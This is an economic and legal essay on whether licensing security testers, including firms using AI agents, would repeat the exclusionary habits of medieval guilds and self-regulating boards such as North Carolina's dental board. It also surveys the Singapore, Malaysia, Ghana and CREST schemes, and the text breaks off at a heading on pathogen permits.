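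Admission also cost money. In the sixteenth century, the Paris grocers' guild charged a journeyman about nine years' wages. Some guilds limited the number of masters as well. Paris had half a million inhabitants in the seventeenth century, but its guilds allowed no more than 20 master metal-engravers and 72 master clockmakers.

The guild still regulated a master's work after admitting him. It set rules for materials, methods and finished goods, and its inspectors checked some of the results. A weaver might need the guild's seal on each cloth.

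Guilds relied on rulers and town governments to grant their monopolies and punish people who broke the rules. In 1669 a town court fined the weaver Hannss Schrotter a maidservant's annual wage for letting a female servant weave. In 1742 a court jailed a villager's wife for selling nails from elsewhere, after the local nailsmith complained. In return, guilds gave rulers gifts, loans and political support, and helped them collect taxes. The loans were especially useful because a ruler could spend the money before any taxes came in.

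### Cartels or schools?

Ogilvie concludes that guilds mainly enriched their members at the expense of customers and outsiders, much as Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. Her article draws on archives and on other historians' studies of towns from Spain to Bohemia. Her 2019 book, *The European Guilds*, reaches the same conclusion. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019), she writes that guilds "tended to do what was best for guild members".

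Very few guilds admitted women, although a master's widow could often continue his business with fewer rights. Most also excluded Jews, migrants, former serfs and people born outside marriage. A German jurist explained in 1780 that crafts were closed even to women who knew the work as well as men did. According to Ogilvie, guilds fought unlicensed women and Jews because customers were willing to hire them and they were as skilled as guild members.

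Epstein (1998), in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, argued that guilds existed mainly to make training worthwhile. Suppose an apprentice spoils materials and needs teaching, which costs his master 10 florins a year for three years, and then earns him 10 florins a year for four more. The master gains 10 florins if the apprentice stays all seven years, but loses 30 if a rival hires him after three. Masters who expected to lose their apprentices would train fewer of them.

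A guild could reduce this risk by forbidding masters to hire one another's runaway apprentices. It could also punish a master who used an apprentice as cheap labour and taught him nothing. Membership had to be compulsory, or a master could stay outside the guild and hire people its members had paid to train. Testing firms have a similar problem when they train a junior employee who may soon leave for a better-paid job.

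Epstein also thought that guild monopolies were often weak. In 1736 only 32% of Vienna's more than 10,000 master artisans belonged to a guild. Rulers could take privileges away, as Emperor Charles V did in 27 German cities between 1548 and 1552. But Epstein's argument covers only manufacturing. He noted that guilds in service trades seemed more protectionist, and penetration testing is a service.

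Some guilds' admission records are hard to reconcile with his view that guilds existed mainly to provide training. In the mid-eighteenth century, the Paris goldsmiths admitted a quarter of their new masters through special privileges. Another third were masters' sons who had not served an apprenticeship, and fewer than half had trained in the usual way. Among new masters in the Rouen ribbon-makers' guild, fewer than a tenth had done so. The sons may have learned the trade at home, but that does not explain why guilds sold privileges to untrained people.

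Ogilvie also notes that trades such as linen weaving and scythe making had guilds in much of Germany but not in many parts of England and the Low Countries. In many crafts, masters and apprentices made private contracts, which the authorities enforced like any other contract. Epstein notes that people followed informal apprenticeship rules in places where guilds had no legal standing. He used this to show that apprenticeship was more than a way to exclude competitors, but it also suggests that a trade could train people without a monopoly.

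His evidence that many artisans avoided guild membership is more convincing, but a monopoly with many gaps can still do harm. In 1706, unlicensed wigmakers in Paris were paying guild officials bribes equal to one or two years of a journeyman's wages to leave them alone. They would not have paid so much if the guild had been unable to enforce its monopoly.

### Learning from strangers

Guilds may also have helped spread knowledge. Craftsmen had to demonstrate much of what they knew in person because they could not fully explain it in writing. *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr, 2018) presents a mathematical model in which young people learn such skills from older ones, with families, clans, guilds or markets determining who teaches whom.

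Suppose three workshops make 6, 8 and 10 pairs of shoes a week with the same effort. A son who trains only in his father's workshop, the slowest, will make 6 pairs a week. A journeyman who has worked in all three can copy the best method and later teach it to his own apprentices. De la Croix and his colleagues argue that guilds and travelling journeymen help explain why Europe overtook regions where people learned mainly from their extended families.

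This is a good argument for guilds over clans, but a weaker one for guilds over an open market where anyone may learn from anyone. England and the Low Countries were among Europe's most innovative economies, and they did not require journeymen to travel. Guilds also slowed the spread of some inventions. Most European governments blocked imports of cheap ribbons made on a multi-shuttle frame, a machine that the ribbon-makers' guilds opposed. Security testers can already learn from strangers through published research and free tools, so they need a guild for this much less than an eighteenth-century shoemaker did.

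### Who got in

If a guild's monopoly was valuable, its masters had a reason to reserve places for their sons and neighbours. Prak, Crowston and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Access to the Trade* to measure how closed guilds were. They gathered records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21 towns, mainly from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

Most new masters were not masters' children. On average, masters' children made up 26% of new masters in the French guilds and 27% in those of the Low Countries, and in England their share rarely exceeded 20%. Germany had the highest average, at 44%, but this falls to 36% without Wildberg, a small town that Ogilvie had studied in detail. More than 90% of Wildberg's weavers followed their fathers into the trade. Migrants were also common, and locals made up less than half of the new masters in 61% of guilds.

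These shares look even lower compared with those in trades without guilds. More than 60% of textile workers in industrial Lancashire, for example, followed their fathers into the trade. Prak and colleagues conclude that historians have exaggerated how exclusive guilds were.

However, their method measures who entered a guild, not how many people it turned away. A guild that admitted two strangers a year and rejected 50 would appear completely open. The records of masters' children also omit men who entered by marrying a master's daughter. In four guilds in Hildesheim, sons made up 35% of new masters and sons-in-law another 29%. The figures contain little information about women, whom nearly all the guilds excluded. *Thinking Carefully About Inclusiveness* (Ogilvie, 2020) responds to such claims of openness by distinguishing three kinds of inclusiveness, only one of which is the share of people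 who take part in an institution.

Both sides could therefore be right. A guild might admit men born anywhere and still keep prices high by charging an enormous entry fee. An exam for security testers might likewise be open to every nationality and still pass too few people.

### Did guild inspection improve cloth?

Cloth-weaving is a good test of whether guilds protected quality, because some places made cloth under guild rules and others without them. Guild inspectors often had to judge their own colleagues. One German inspector complained in 1660 that "the cloth-sealing takes place very badly" and that anyone who said so made enemies. Inspectors mostly noticed obvious features such as size, which merchants could check for themselves.

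A dispute the following year shows how a guild could misuse its seal. The guild refused to seal the weaver Jacob Zeyher's cloth, saying that it was terrible and that his low prices harmed the guild. Zeyher replied that his customers in Offenburg wanted the cloth that way. If he was right, his customers knew what they were buying, and the guild was protecting its members' prices rather than those customers.

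Weavers without guilds did well. From the fourteenth century to the mid-sixteenth, the Flemish rural district of Hondschoote sold cloth across Europe and outcompeted the guilds in nearby towns. In the eighteenth century, the West Riding of Yorkshire built Europe's most successful worsted industry on "cheap and nasty" cloth, which merchants and customers inspected when they bought it. Weavers without guilds also made luxury goods, such as the fine linen of northern Bohemia.

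Epstein, the guilds' best-known defender, disputed little of this. He thought the guilds' controls on output were mostly harmful, though hard to enforce, and that city authorities or merchants could guarantee quality just as well.

A merchant can feel that a cloth is thin, however, while a client cannot see the flaws that a security tester missed. The success of Yorkshire's weavers is therefore a reason to keep sellers from inspecting their own work, not a reason to leave security testing unchecked. In many successful cloth industries, merchants, towns or the state inspected the cloth.

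### What followed when guilds lost power

Ogilvie gives several examples of what happened after governments weakened or abolished guilds.

| Place and date | What changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch towns, 1750s | Some town governments made guilds lower their entry barriers | Many poorer people, especially women, entered the trades |
| Brno, 1760s | The wool-weavers' guilds lost control over entry and technology | The industry immediately grew |
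| Spanish America, 1778 | The merchant guilds lost their monopoly | Legal trade expanded greatly |
| France, 1791 | The state abolished guilds | Tens of thousands of men and women applied to work in trades that guilds had controlled |
| Aachen, early nineteenth century | The city abolished its guilds | Textile work spread in the countryside, and factories opened in neighbouring towns |

The evidence on entry is stronger than the evidence on output. When women enter a trade soon after a guild has to lower its barriers, the barriers most likely explain their earlier absence. An increase in output could have other causes. Revolutionary France changed much more than its guilds, and some of the growth in Spanish American trade may have been smuggling that merchants no longer had to hide. Governments may also have acted against guilds where industry was already about to grow.

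Training may have suffered in some places. Epstein notes that as guilds lost influence in late eighteenth-century England, more apprentices left before finishing their terms. They may have learned less, or found that they did not need seven years to learn the trade.

### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

Modern professions have a bargain with the state that resembles the guilds'. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* describes this "grand bargain", in which a profession regulates itself in the interest of public safety and in exchange receives public trust and little government interference. A dispute about teeth whitening, recounted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), tested how far American law allows a profession to use its power to regulate itself against its competitors.

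Practising dentists, elected by the state's other dentists, held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. A dental hygienist held the seventh, and a consumer appointed by the governor held the eighth. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 non-dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices, and few warned of harm to customers.

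The board put one of its dentists in charge of an investigation, and its hygienist and consumer members took no part. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in those years had earned substantial fees from whitening teeth. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and the manufacturers of their products to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also wrote to shopping malls, suggesting that they expel the whiteners who rented kiosks, and the whitening businesses left the market.

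But the state's dental law did not mention teeth whitening, which did not exist when legislators wrote it. The board could have proposed a formal rule, which a commission appointed by the legislature would have reviewed, or sued the whiteners and let a judge decide whether they were practising dentistry. It sent letters instead, avoiding both kinds of review.

In 2010 the FTC accused the board of unfairly excluding competitors. It later rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that teeth whitening by non-dentists was safe. The board claimed to be exempt from antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from joining together to shut out rivals. It argued that it was part of the state, and since 1943 the Supreme Court has let states restrict competition as a matter of public policy.

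The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. It held that when a controlling number of a board's decision-makers are "active market participants" in the occupation they regulate, the board is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The Court was concerned that people in the dentists' position might confuse their own interests with the state's, though it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

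The supervisor does not have to manage the board from day to day, but it has to examine the substance of a decision that restricts competition and have the power to veto or change it. An unused power of review is not enough. The supervisor also cannot be an active participant in the same market.

The ruling did not prohibit licensing. North Carolina's legislature could still have passed a law that allowed only dentists to whiten teeth, but legislators would have had to defend it to voters.

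A licensing law for security testers would often leave similar gaps. Suppose a 2027 law reserves "penetration testing" for licence holders, and a start-up later sells software that finds and repairs flaws without writing a report. A board of testers could decide that this is penetration testing and send warning letters to the start-up's customers. The start-up might lose those customers long before a court ruled on the board's decision.

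### How many boards look like North Carolina's

Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, examined the laws that set up all 1,790 state licensing boards in the United States. She counted only boards for occupations that legally require education, experience or an exam, excluding certification and simple registration. For 1,515 boards (85%), the law required a majority of members to be licensed by the board itself. About 78% of all the boards could make rules.

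Practitioners often had more control than the law suggested. Allensworth read the minutes of more than 80 boards and found that lay seats were especially likely to be empty. Connecticut left a lay seat on its board for shorthand reporters vacant for five years. New Jersey's board for court reporters was supposed to have six members, but on several occasions it made decisions with only two present, both professionals. South Carolina did not let the lay member of its dental board vote on licensing exams.

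These figures measure board membership, not the quality of the boards' decisions. A board of dentists may set sensible rules, since dentists know more than most people about how dental procedures can go wrong. At the hearing in the North Carolina case, Justice Breyer said a state might reasonably prefer that brain surgeons, rather than bureaucrats, decide who may perform brain surgery.

Allensworth, however, found more than a dozen lawsuits against boards within about two years of the ruling. Several accused boards of blocking new ways of working. Teladoc, a telemedicine company, challenged a Texas rule that required doctors to meet patients in person before treating them remotely. A security board could similarly require testers to visit a client before running an AI agent. The visit might occasionally prevent a mistake, but it would always add to the cost of an otherwise cheap remote test.

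Control by practitioners can also make a board too lenient with people it has already licensed. The podcast Freakonomics reports Allensworth's view that boards help too many bad actors keep working. Ogilvie similarly found that guilds punished their members' poor work too mildly to deter it. A profession can therefore serve clients badly by being strict with newcomers and lenient with its own members.

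### Rules that invite exclusion and rules that limit it

The history of guilds and boards suggests that a few details of a licensing law have a large effect on who gets in.

| Question for the law | Answer that makes exclusion easy | Answer that makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board? | Mostly working testers | Testers, but never as a majority of those voting |
| Who writes and marks the exam? | Firms that would compete with the candidates | Examiners who gain nothing from failures and do not see names |
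| Who is exempt? | Every existing tester, permanently | Nobody, but existing testers get time to pass |
| How many licences are there? | A fixed number | One for everyone who meets the standard |
| Who hears an appeal? | The same board | A tribunal that can order the board to issue a licence |
| Who reviews new restrictions? | Nobody, unless an excluded firm sues | An official who must approve each one |

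Some evidence suggests that guilds were more closed to outsiders when they held political power. Prak and colleagues found that masters' children made up an average of 39% of new masters where guilds had some formal power in local government, and 25% where they had none. This difference could have other causes, because guilds had such power in only a minority of the towns. Ghent is more persuasive because its guilds lost, regained and again lost political power. They could exclude outsiders while they had a strong voice in the city's government. The Habsburg rulers removed that voice in the 1540s and made the guilds more accessible, and did so again after the guilds had regained power for a few years.

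Allensworth recommends that professionals never outnumber other members at a meeting and that every member have an equal vote. She would apply the same limit to committees, because a balanced board can hand its admissions decisions to a committee of practitioners. The other members also need relevant knowledge. The public members of a Texas acupuncture board included an interior designer and a retired schoolteacher, and none claimed experience representing consumers. A security board could instead appoint an economist, an independent researcher and someone who runs computer systems for a small hospital.

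A fair exam doesn't help applicants who aren't allowed to take it. In 1757 Franz Strickner, a stonemason from a small Austrian town, asked Vienna's council for help because the guild would not examine his masterpiece. He had taken over a master's workshop, but the guild preferred to give the place to a local master's son. A licensing law could prevent this by giving every applicant the right to take the exam within, say, 60 days.

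Grandfathering helps win practitioners' support for a licence, but it also protects some of the people the licence is meant to exclude. If 40 of 100 existing testing firms do poor work and the law exempts all 100, the exam will at first protect clients from none of those 40. Giving existing firms two years to pass the same exam as newcomers would protect clients sooner, without forcing good firms to close while their staff prepared.

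Quotas can turn a licence into property. In the butchers' guild of 's-Hertogenbosch, a Dutch town, members privately owned a fixed number of stalls in the meat hall. In the second half of the eighteenth century, every new member was the son or son-in-law of another, and the guild admitted some of them as toddlers. The commander of the local garrison complained that butchers were overcharging his soldiers, so in 1770 the town let in outside suppliers. Three years later the guild complained that the newcomers were cheap only because their meat was poor. The town then restored the guild's privileges on condition that it kept prices down.

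Outside review can fail too, if the reviewer benefits from the restriction. Kings and town councils could have overruled the guilds, but many of them depended on the guilds' loans and gifts. A modern reviewer should not rely on licence fees for its budget, which makes review expensive for taxpayers. Colorado's regulatory department studies licensing rules but had no power to veto them when Allensworth wrote. Its division for professions employed 202 people and cost $17.7 million a year. After the Supreme Court's ruling, Georgia required its governor to approve or veto boards' rules. A governor is accountable to voters but may not have time to read a rule about penetration tests closely.

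### How far an AI company resembles a guild

Like a guild, an AI company that runs an access programme decides who may use something valuable, writes its own criteria and can expel people. But a master weaver usually lost customers when the guild admitted another weaver, while an AI company usually gains a paying customer when it approves another testing firm. The company therefore has a financial reason to refuse a firm only if it expects that firm to cause trouble, for instance by misusing the model and damaging the company's reputation.

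The incentive changes if the company also sells security tests. Suppose it earns $1,000 in profit on each automated test, and the 500 new firms would each take three clients from it. Approving them would cost the company $1.5 million in lost profit, more than the $1 million it would gain from selling them access. Like North Carolina's dentists, it could then decide whether its cheaper competitors stayed in business.

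OpenAI could already face this conflict, because it offers its security models directly to organisations that might otherwise pay a consultant to check their code, and it decides which consultants may use those models. Outsiders cannot tell whether competition has influenced any of its decisions. A company that sells no security tests itself might still favour its largest customers by giving them early access.

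An AI company has much less power over the people it refuses than a guild did. It cannot ask a court to jail someone for testing a network without its model. A refused tester can lawfully keep working with other tools, whereas a weaver refused by a guild might have had to move to another town or work illegally. AI companies also have less reason to oppose new technology, because they sell it. A board of established testers would be more like a guild in this respect, because cheap automated tests could make its members' skills less valuable.

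Government involvement can strengthen the resemblance to guilds. In June 2026, US officials named the organisations that could use Anthropic's Mythos 5. A company that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model has a reason to accept their choice of users, much as a guild had a reason to lend money to the ruler who protected its monopoly. The resemblance would be stronger still if a law made security testing without an AI company's approval a crime.

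American antitrust law would treat these cases differently because the dental board was a group of competitors acting together under state authority, while a single company usually has more freedom to choose its customers. But if a state let an AI company that also sold tests decide who received a licence, the company could probably claim the state's exemption from antitrust law only if the state actively supervised it. An official would have to examine the company's refusals and be able to reverse them.

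## Where security testers are already licensed or accredited

At least three countries (Singapore, Malaysia and Ghana) require a licence to sell penetration tests. They license the service as a whole, with no separate licence for using AI. In Britain a tester needs no licence, but the government and some other buyers look for particular credentials. In 2009 American senators proposed a national licence for some security workers, but Congress never passed the bill.

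### How Singapore came to license firms instead of employees

Singapore first planned to license individual penetration testers as well as the firms that employed them. The government received 92 submissions on the draft law, according to the Ministry of Communications and Information and Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Public Consultation Paper on the Draft Cybersecurity Bill* (2017). Some respondents warned that global firms often send staff from overseas offices at short notice, which would be difficult if each person needed a Singapore licence. Others thought voluntary accreditation could achieve the same aims.

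Officials dropped the licence for individual employees. They also limited the scheme to penetration testing and managed monitoring, in which a firm watches a client's systems for signs of attack. Both were already common, and officials did not want to hold back newer services.

Friedman thought trades usually push for their own licensing. In Singapore the government proposed the licence, and several respondents asked it to simplify the scheme or make it voluntary. But this is only weak evidence against his theory, because the respondents also included buyers of security services and members of the public.

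### What the licence requires

The licensing rules took effect on 11 April 2022, under Part 5 of the Cybersecurity Act 2018. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore gave existing firms six months to apply and let those that applied in time keep working until it decided on their applications (*CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers*, 2022). Anyone who sells either service without a licence can be fined up to S$50,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. A two-year licence cost S$1,000 for a business and S$500 for an individual, with half off in the first year. For a firm that does 20 tests a year, the full fee comes to S$25 a test.

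The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wanted to protect clients, who know less than the seller about the quality of a test and have to give testers access to sensitive systems. But at first it did not set a standard for the tests. It explained in its *Industry Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2022) that it wanted a "light-touch" scheme that would not hold back the industry.

The original licence mainly checked character, which made it closer to a permit than to an occupational licence. Officials looked at whether a firm's directors and managers had convictions for fraud or dishonesty, had gone bankrupt or had lost an earlier licence. A conviction was not an automatic bar, because officials also considered how serious and how recent it was. The Cybersecurity Services Regulation Office's *FAQs* (2022) also told applicants to describe their relevant qualifications or experience. If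 no director or manager had any, the firm could submit the CV of an employee who would supervise the work.

Licensed firms must keep records for at least three years of who each client was, who did the work, when they did it and what type of service they provided. If a client's data leaks a year after a test, investigators can identify the testers who had access. An unlicensed firm cannot sue over an unpaid bill, but it is not an offence to hire one.

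Ordinary firms, freelancers, subcontractors and resellers all need the licence. Employees do not need their own, and in-house teams do not need one. Some respondents wanted one licence to cover a whole corporate group, which would have benefited large firms, but the agency refused because clients might not know which company in the group was doing the work.

Foreign firms that serve the Singapore market also need a licence. Each of their overseas directors and managers must provide a certificate from their home country showing no criminal convictions, with a certified translation if it is not in English. LAC's *Licensed by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), effective January 2023* (2023) shows that a Japanese firm obtained licences for both services. Its testing licence number ends in 0321. If the regulator numbers licences in order, it had issued a few hundred by early 2023, but it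 may number applications instead.

### Which AI tools the Singapore licence covers

The Act, as reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, defines a cybersecurity service as one provided for reward to protect somebody else's computer. The agency distinguishes penetration tests from vulnerability scans, which look for flaws without breaking through the client's defences and need no licence. Supplying a program for customers to install also needs no licence if the supplier gives no further help.

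Under these distinctions, whether a company needs a licence can depend on how it delivers its AI product. Suppose a start-up builds an agent that can break into a company's network. It probably needs no licence if it sells the agent as a program that clients install and run themselves. If it runs the agent on its own computers and sends clients a report, it is probably selling a penetration test and does need one, even though the attack on the client's network is much the same.

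It is less clear how the rules apply to cyber-permissive models. Customers usually use these models over the internet instead of installing them, but the AI company does not itself agree to test anyone's network. The company probably would not need a licence to supply a model to a testing firm, though the rules predate these products and the regulator could decide otherwise. A bank that used the model to test its own systems would not need a licence.

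Singapore's licence therefore gives firms little protection from software that lets clients do the work themselves. This limits how far the licence can entrench those firms, but it also means the licence does less to prevent accidents as more clients run their own agents.

### Stricter rules in 2026

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore tightened its licensing scheme in February 2026. Its *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) gives licensed firms until 31 December 2026 to obtain the third of five levels of the Cyber Trust mark, a government-backed certificate for an organisation's own security. After that, firms will need the certificate to apply for or renew a licence.

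The mark deals with a real danger, since a criminal who breaks into a testing firm might find reports of unfixed flaws at dozens of its clients. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *CSA to Raise Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Information Infrastructure Owners (Factsheet)* (2026) notes that the mark has also covered AI security since 2025. But the mark does not measure how many flaws a firm's testers find, so a firm could protect its own computers well and still do poor tests.

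Firms can use ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard, instead of the mark. The agency rejected another common credential, SOC 2 Type II, because the audits behind it vary in scope and rigour. Some respondents complained about the burden on small firms and individuals and suggested letting them submit a package of existing evidence. The agency agreed to study other routes but insisted on the same minimum standard for firms of every size.

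The agency also eased some requirements. It dropped a plan to require a second certificate, for data protection, after respondents pointed out that penetration testers handle little personal data. It extended the licence from two years to five, and gave firms 30 days instead of 14 to report important changes. But the longer term makes renewals less frequent, and in 2022 the agency had described them as an important way to check that licensees were still fit to hold a licence. Firms must still report new convictions for dishonesty between renewals, but a dishonest firm might not do so.

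The two founders of the six-month-old testing firm would have found Singapore's original scheme easier to enter than Anthropic's Red Team Access. Singapore set no minimum age for a firm, and the regulator expected to decide within about eight weeks. From 2027 the founders would also need the certificate before selling their first test, whereas existing firms had ten months to get it while they kept trading.

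The cost of certification could matter much more than the licence fee. If getting and keeping the certificate cost S$20,000 a year, a firm that did 20 tests would pay S$1,000 a test, 40 times the original fee, while a firm that did 1,000 would pay S$20 a test. The scheme began with almost no barrier to entry and had a substantial one less than four years later, though the agency may be right that a small firm with access to a bank's network needs good security as much as a large one.

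Singapore is also returning to the idea of assessing individuals. Wong (2026) reports in *New accreditation framework for cybersecurity professionals to be piloted in 2027* that the new scheme should help employers identify people with the right skills. While the government was still studying the idea, Tan, a minister, said in *Opening Address by SMS Tan Kiat How at the AiSP Cybersecurity Awards* that one question was whether accreditation should be voluntary or mandatory. A mandatory version would bring back much of what officials abandoned in 2017.

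The standards will include skill with AI. According to The Business Times' *Business judgement, AI proficiency key as cyber defender roles evolve* (2026), security workers will need to recognise when an AI system has made a mistake or been manipulated, and know how to fix the problem safely. The agency based this partly on a survey of 1,000 organisations. A test of these skills would measure what a person adds to the model's work.

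### Malaysia and Ghana

Malaysia licenses the same two services as Singapore. The Government of Malaysia's *Cyber Security (Licensing of Cyber Security Service Provider) Regulations 2024* (2024) came into force on 26 August 2024 and exempt services provided by government bodies. The regulator, NACSA, began accepting applications that October. A company applying for a licence must pay a processing fee, describe its qualifications and experience, and name one person responsible for the application.

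Malaysia's maximum penalties are much harsher than Singapore's. ASEAN Briefing's *Malaysia's Cyber Security Act 2024* lists a fine of 500,000 ringgit (about $106,000) and ten years in prison. A freelancer who misunderstood the rules would risk a much heavier punishment in Malaysia, although courts may rarely impose the maximum.

PwC explains that Malaysia's licensing requirement exempts work on computer systems outside the country and work for a related company. The location of the system therefore matters more than the location of the tester. A firm in Jakarta would seem to need a licence to test a server in Kuala Lumpur, and a client with servers in both cities might need a licensed tester only for those in Kuala Lumpur.

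Ghana regulates more people and services than Singapore. Its Cyber Security Authority began taking applications in March 2023 under the Cybersecurity Act 2020. The authority licenses firms and separately accredits individual professionals, which Singapore does not plan to pilot until 2027. The scheme also covers services such as digital forensics, the recovery and analysis of evidence from computers.

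| | Singapore | Malaysia | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Cybersecurity Act 2018 | Cyber Security Act 2024 | Cybersecurity Act 2020 |
| Applications opened | April 2022 | October 2024 | March 2023 |
| Services | Penetration testing and managed monitoring | Penetration testing and managed monitoring | A wider range, including digital forensics |
| People covered | Firms and freelancers, but not employees | Firms and individuals who offer the services | Firms, plus accreditation for individual professionals |

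### Credentials that work as a gate

Anyone in Britain can legally sell a penetration test, but some clients accept only approved firms. The best example is CHECK, a scheme in which the National Cyber Security Centre, a government body, approves firms to test systems for government and other important public services. A firm without approval can still work for a shop or a private bank, so a firm that loses CHECK status loses access to only part of the market.

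The UK Cyber Security Council awards professional titles to individuals, up to chartered status, as professional bodies do for engineers. The titles are voluntary, but the government's planned defence for security researchers would give a legal privilege to those the Council accredits.

CREST accredits firms and examines individuals, and its credentials matter outside Britain, including in Singapore. Owners of Singapore's critical infrastructure must have their ordinary IT systems tested at least once a year, and the computers that control physical equipment every two years. According to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Lim, Alfred and colleagues, 2026), the owners must make sure their testers have industry-recognised accreditation. A buyer's guide from the Cybersecurity Services Regulation Office directs clients to CREST's list of firms. A new firm in Singapore may therefore need both a government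 licence and a private credential to win the most valuable contracts. The licence has not made certification unnecessary, probably because it did not measure skill.

An exam can lose its value if some candidates know its contents in advance. In August 2020 someone anonymously published files online that appeared to be material NCC Group, a large British testing firm, used to prepare staff for CREST's exams. CREST suspended some exams and began an investigation.

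The risk of candidates sharing exam content is greater at a large employer. Suppose a practical exam uses the same ten networks for several years. A firm that sends 50 people could piece together descriptions of all ten, while a self-taught tester would see only one. The firm's staff might then pass more often without being any better at the job. An examining body can reduce this advantage by building new networks for each sitting, but that makes the exam more expensive. The unfairness would do more harm under a compulsory licence, because a candidate who failed could not work while waiting to try again.

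### CREST's rules for testing with AI

CREST opened applications for its AI-enabled testing accreditation on 28 July 2026 and said that more than 50 members had already started the process. It had accredited ten firms by 3 September. Compare the Cloud's *CREST introduces first independent AI standards for accredited cybersecurity providers* reports that just over 100 organisations, more than 10% of CREST's members, had signed an earlier CREST charter on AI. This suggests that CREST has around 1,000 members or fewer, about 1% of which had the new accreditation after five weeks.

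A voluntary accreditation can still carry a penalty. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, said CREST could enforce the AI rules through its existing complaints and disciplinary process (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). A firm that let an AI agent attack the wrong company could lose a credential that its clients require.

CREST's own AI working group wrote the standards, and an executive at one member firm said they drew on the experience of industry leaders. This brings practical knowledge to the standards, but it also creates the problem Leland described, in which a profession sets its own standard too high. The early results do not show obvious favouritism towards the largest firms. None of the ten firms Poireault lists is among the consultancies or security companies that OpenAI named as partners in August, and the ten come from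 several countries, including Britain, India and the United States. However, every firm also had to qualify for CREST's ordinary testing accreditation, so the list cannot show how many newcomers that requirement keeps out.

CREST added another accreditation in August, for firms that test the security of AI systems. SecurityBrief reports that applicants must already hold the penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. A firm that only looks for ways to manipulate chatbots would need to qualify in ordinary network testing too. Some of the skills overlap, but the firm might pay for an assessment of services it never intends to sell.

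### Proposals and detective licences in the United States

In April 2009, Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2009, S. 773. It would have required the Commerce Department to create a national programme for licensing and certifying security professionals. Starting three years after enactment, only people with a licence could have provided security services to a federal agency or to a network that the president had designated as critical infrastructure. Unlike Singapore's scheme, it would have covered individual employees, but it would not have affected a freelancer who tested websites for small shops.

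Four years later, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and technology, examined the wider question in *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013). It concluded that cybersecurity was too broad and varied to treat as a single occupation. It recommended professionalizing a particular occupation within the field only if the work was well defined and fairly stable, the change could fix a known shortcoming, and the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. It also warned that strict entry requirements could keep out capable people when employers already had trouble finding enough.

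Penetration testing is better defined than cybersecurity as a whole, so it comes closer to meeting the Council's conditions. The work was probably also more stable in 2013 than in 2026, when a new AI model can change how testers spend their day. A rule requiring written permission would survive such changes much better than a syllabus on particular tools.

Some American states came to regulate parts of the industry unintentionally, through laws for private investigators. In 2007 Texas extended its definition of investigation to include analysing non-public computer data. Computer repair shops feared they might now need an investigator's licence to find out who had put a virus on a customer's machine. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that often challenges licensing rules, sued on behalf of several shops in 2008, objecting that the licence required a criminal justice degree or a three-year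 apprenticeship with a licensed investigator.

Neither requirement would teach somebody to recover deleted files safely, and the accountants' extra year of college has a similar weakness. In August 2008 the American Bar Association, the main national body for lawyers, urged states not to require detective licences for digital forensics or for testing networks for vulnerabilities. Lawyers had their own interest in the matter, because they hire forensic experts and the requirement would have left them fewer to choose from.

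Texas's broad definition left repair shops unsure whether they needed a licence. Singapore avoided much of this problem by exempting in-house work, unpaid work and vulnerability scans.

### How researchers could measure the effects

Nobody appears to have compared any of these schemes with a similar market without one. The number of licences shows how many firms complied, but not how many gave up or never started. A list of accredited firms does not show whether they find more flaws than other firms.

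The timing of Singapore's licence makes a better study possible. Most of the country's Cybersecurity Act took effect in 2018, but the licence came almost four years later, so researchers could separate its effect from that of the rest of the law. Malaysia, which did not accept its first licence applications until October 2024, could serve as the unlicensed comparison for the two and a half years after Singapore's licence began.

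To measure entry, researchers could use business registers and archived websites to count the firms that started selling penetration tests each year. Suppose the number in Singapore fell from 30 a year before the licence to 24 afterwards, while the number in Malaysia rose from 20 to 22. If Singapore's number had risen at Malaysia's rate, it would have reached 33, so the estimated effect of the licence would be nine fewer firms a year, a fall of 27%. Researchers would have to check that the two countries had followed similar trends before 2022, which the pandemic might make difficult.

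Quality is harder to measure after the fact. Banks with offices in both countries could give researchers their old test reports, with names removed, and records of the software they were running at the time. The researchers could then count the serious, publicly known flaws that testers should have found but missed. Finding no improvement would be weak evidence about whether an exam helps, because Singapore's original licence did not require one. The banks' reports would also leave out small clients, who are least able to judge a test themselves.

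The 2026 certificate rule allows another comparison within Singapore. Some firms already had ISO/IEC 27001 certification when the agency announced the rule, so it cost them little. Others of the same size had to seek certification from scratch. Researchers could follow both groups through 2027 and 2028 and record how many closed, raised their prices or stopped serving small clients. Firms already have to keep a record of every client and test for three years, so those willing to take part would have most of the data. If many more of the uncertified firms left the market, and clients of the remaining firms suffered no fewer leaks, the rule would have mainly protected the firms that were already certified.

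## Would a licence keep the tools from attackers?

Most of the evidence on occupational licensing concerns incompetence, because very few people become midwives or accountants intending to harm someone. Permits for dangerous items are a better guide to whether a licence would prevent misuse, and there is useful evidence from American rules on pathogens and guns.

### Permits for dangerous pathogens

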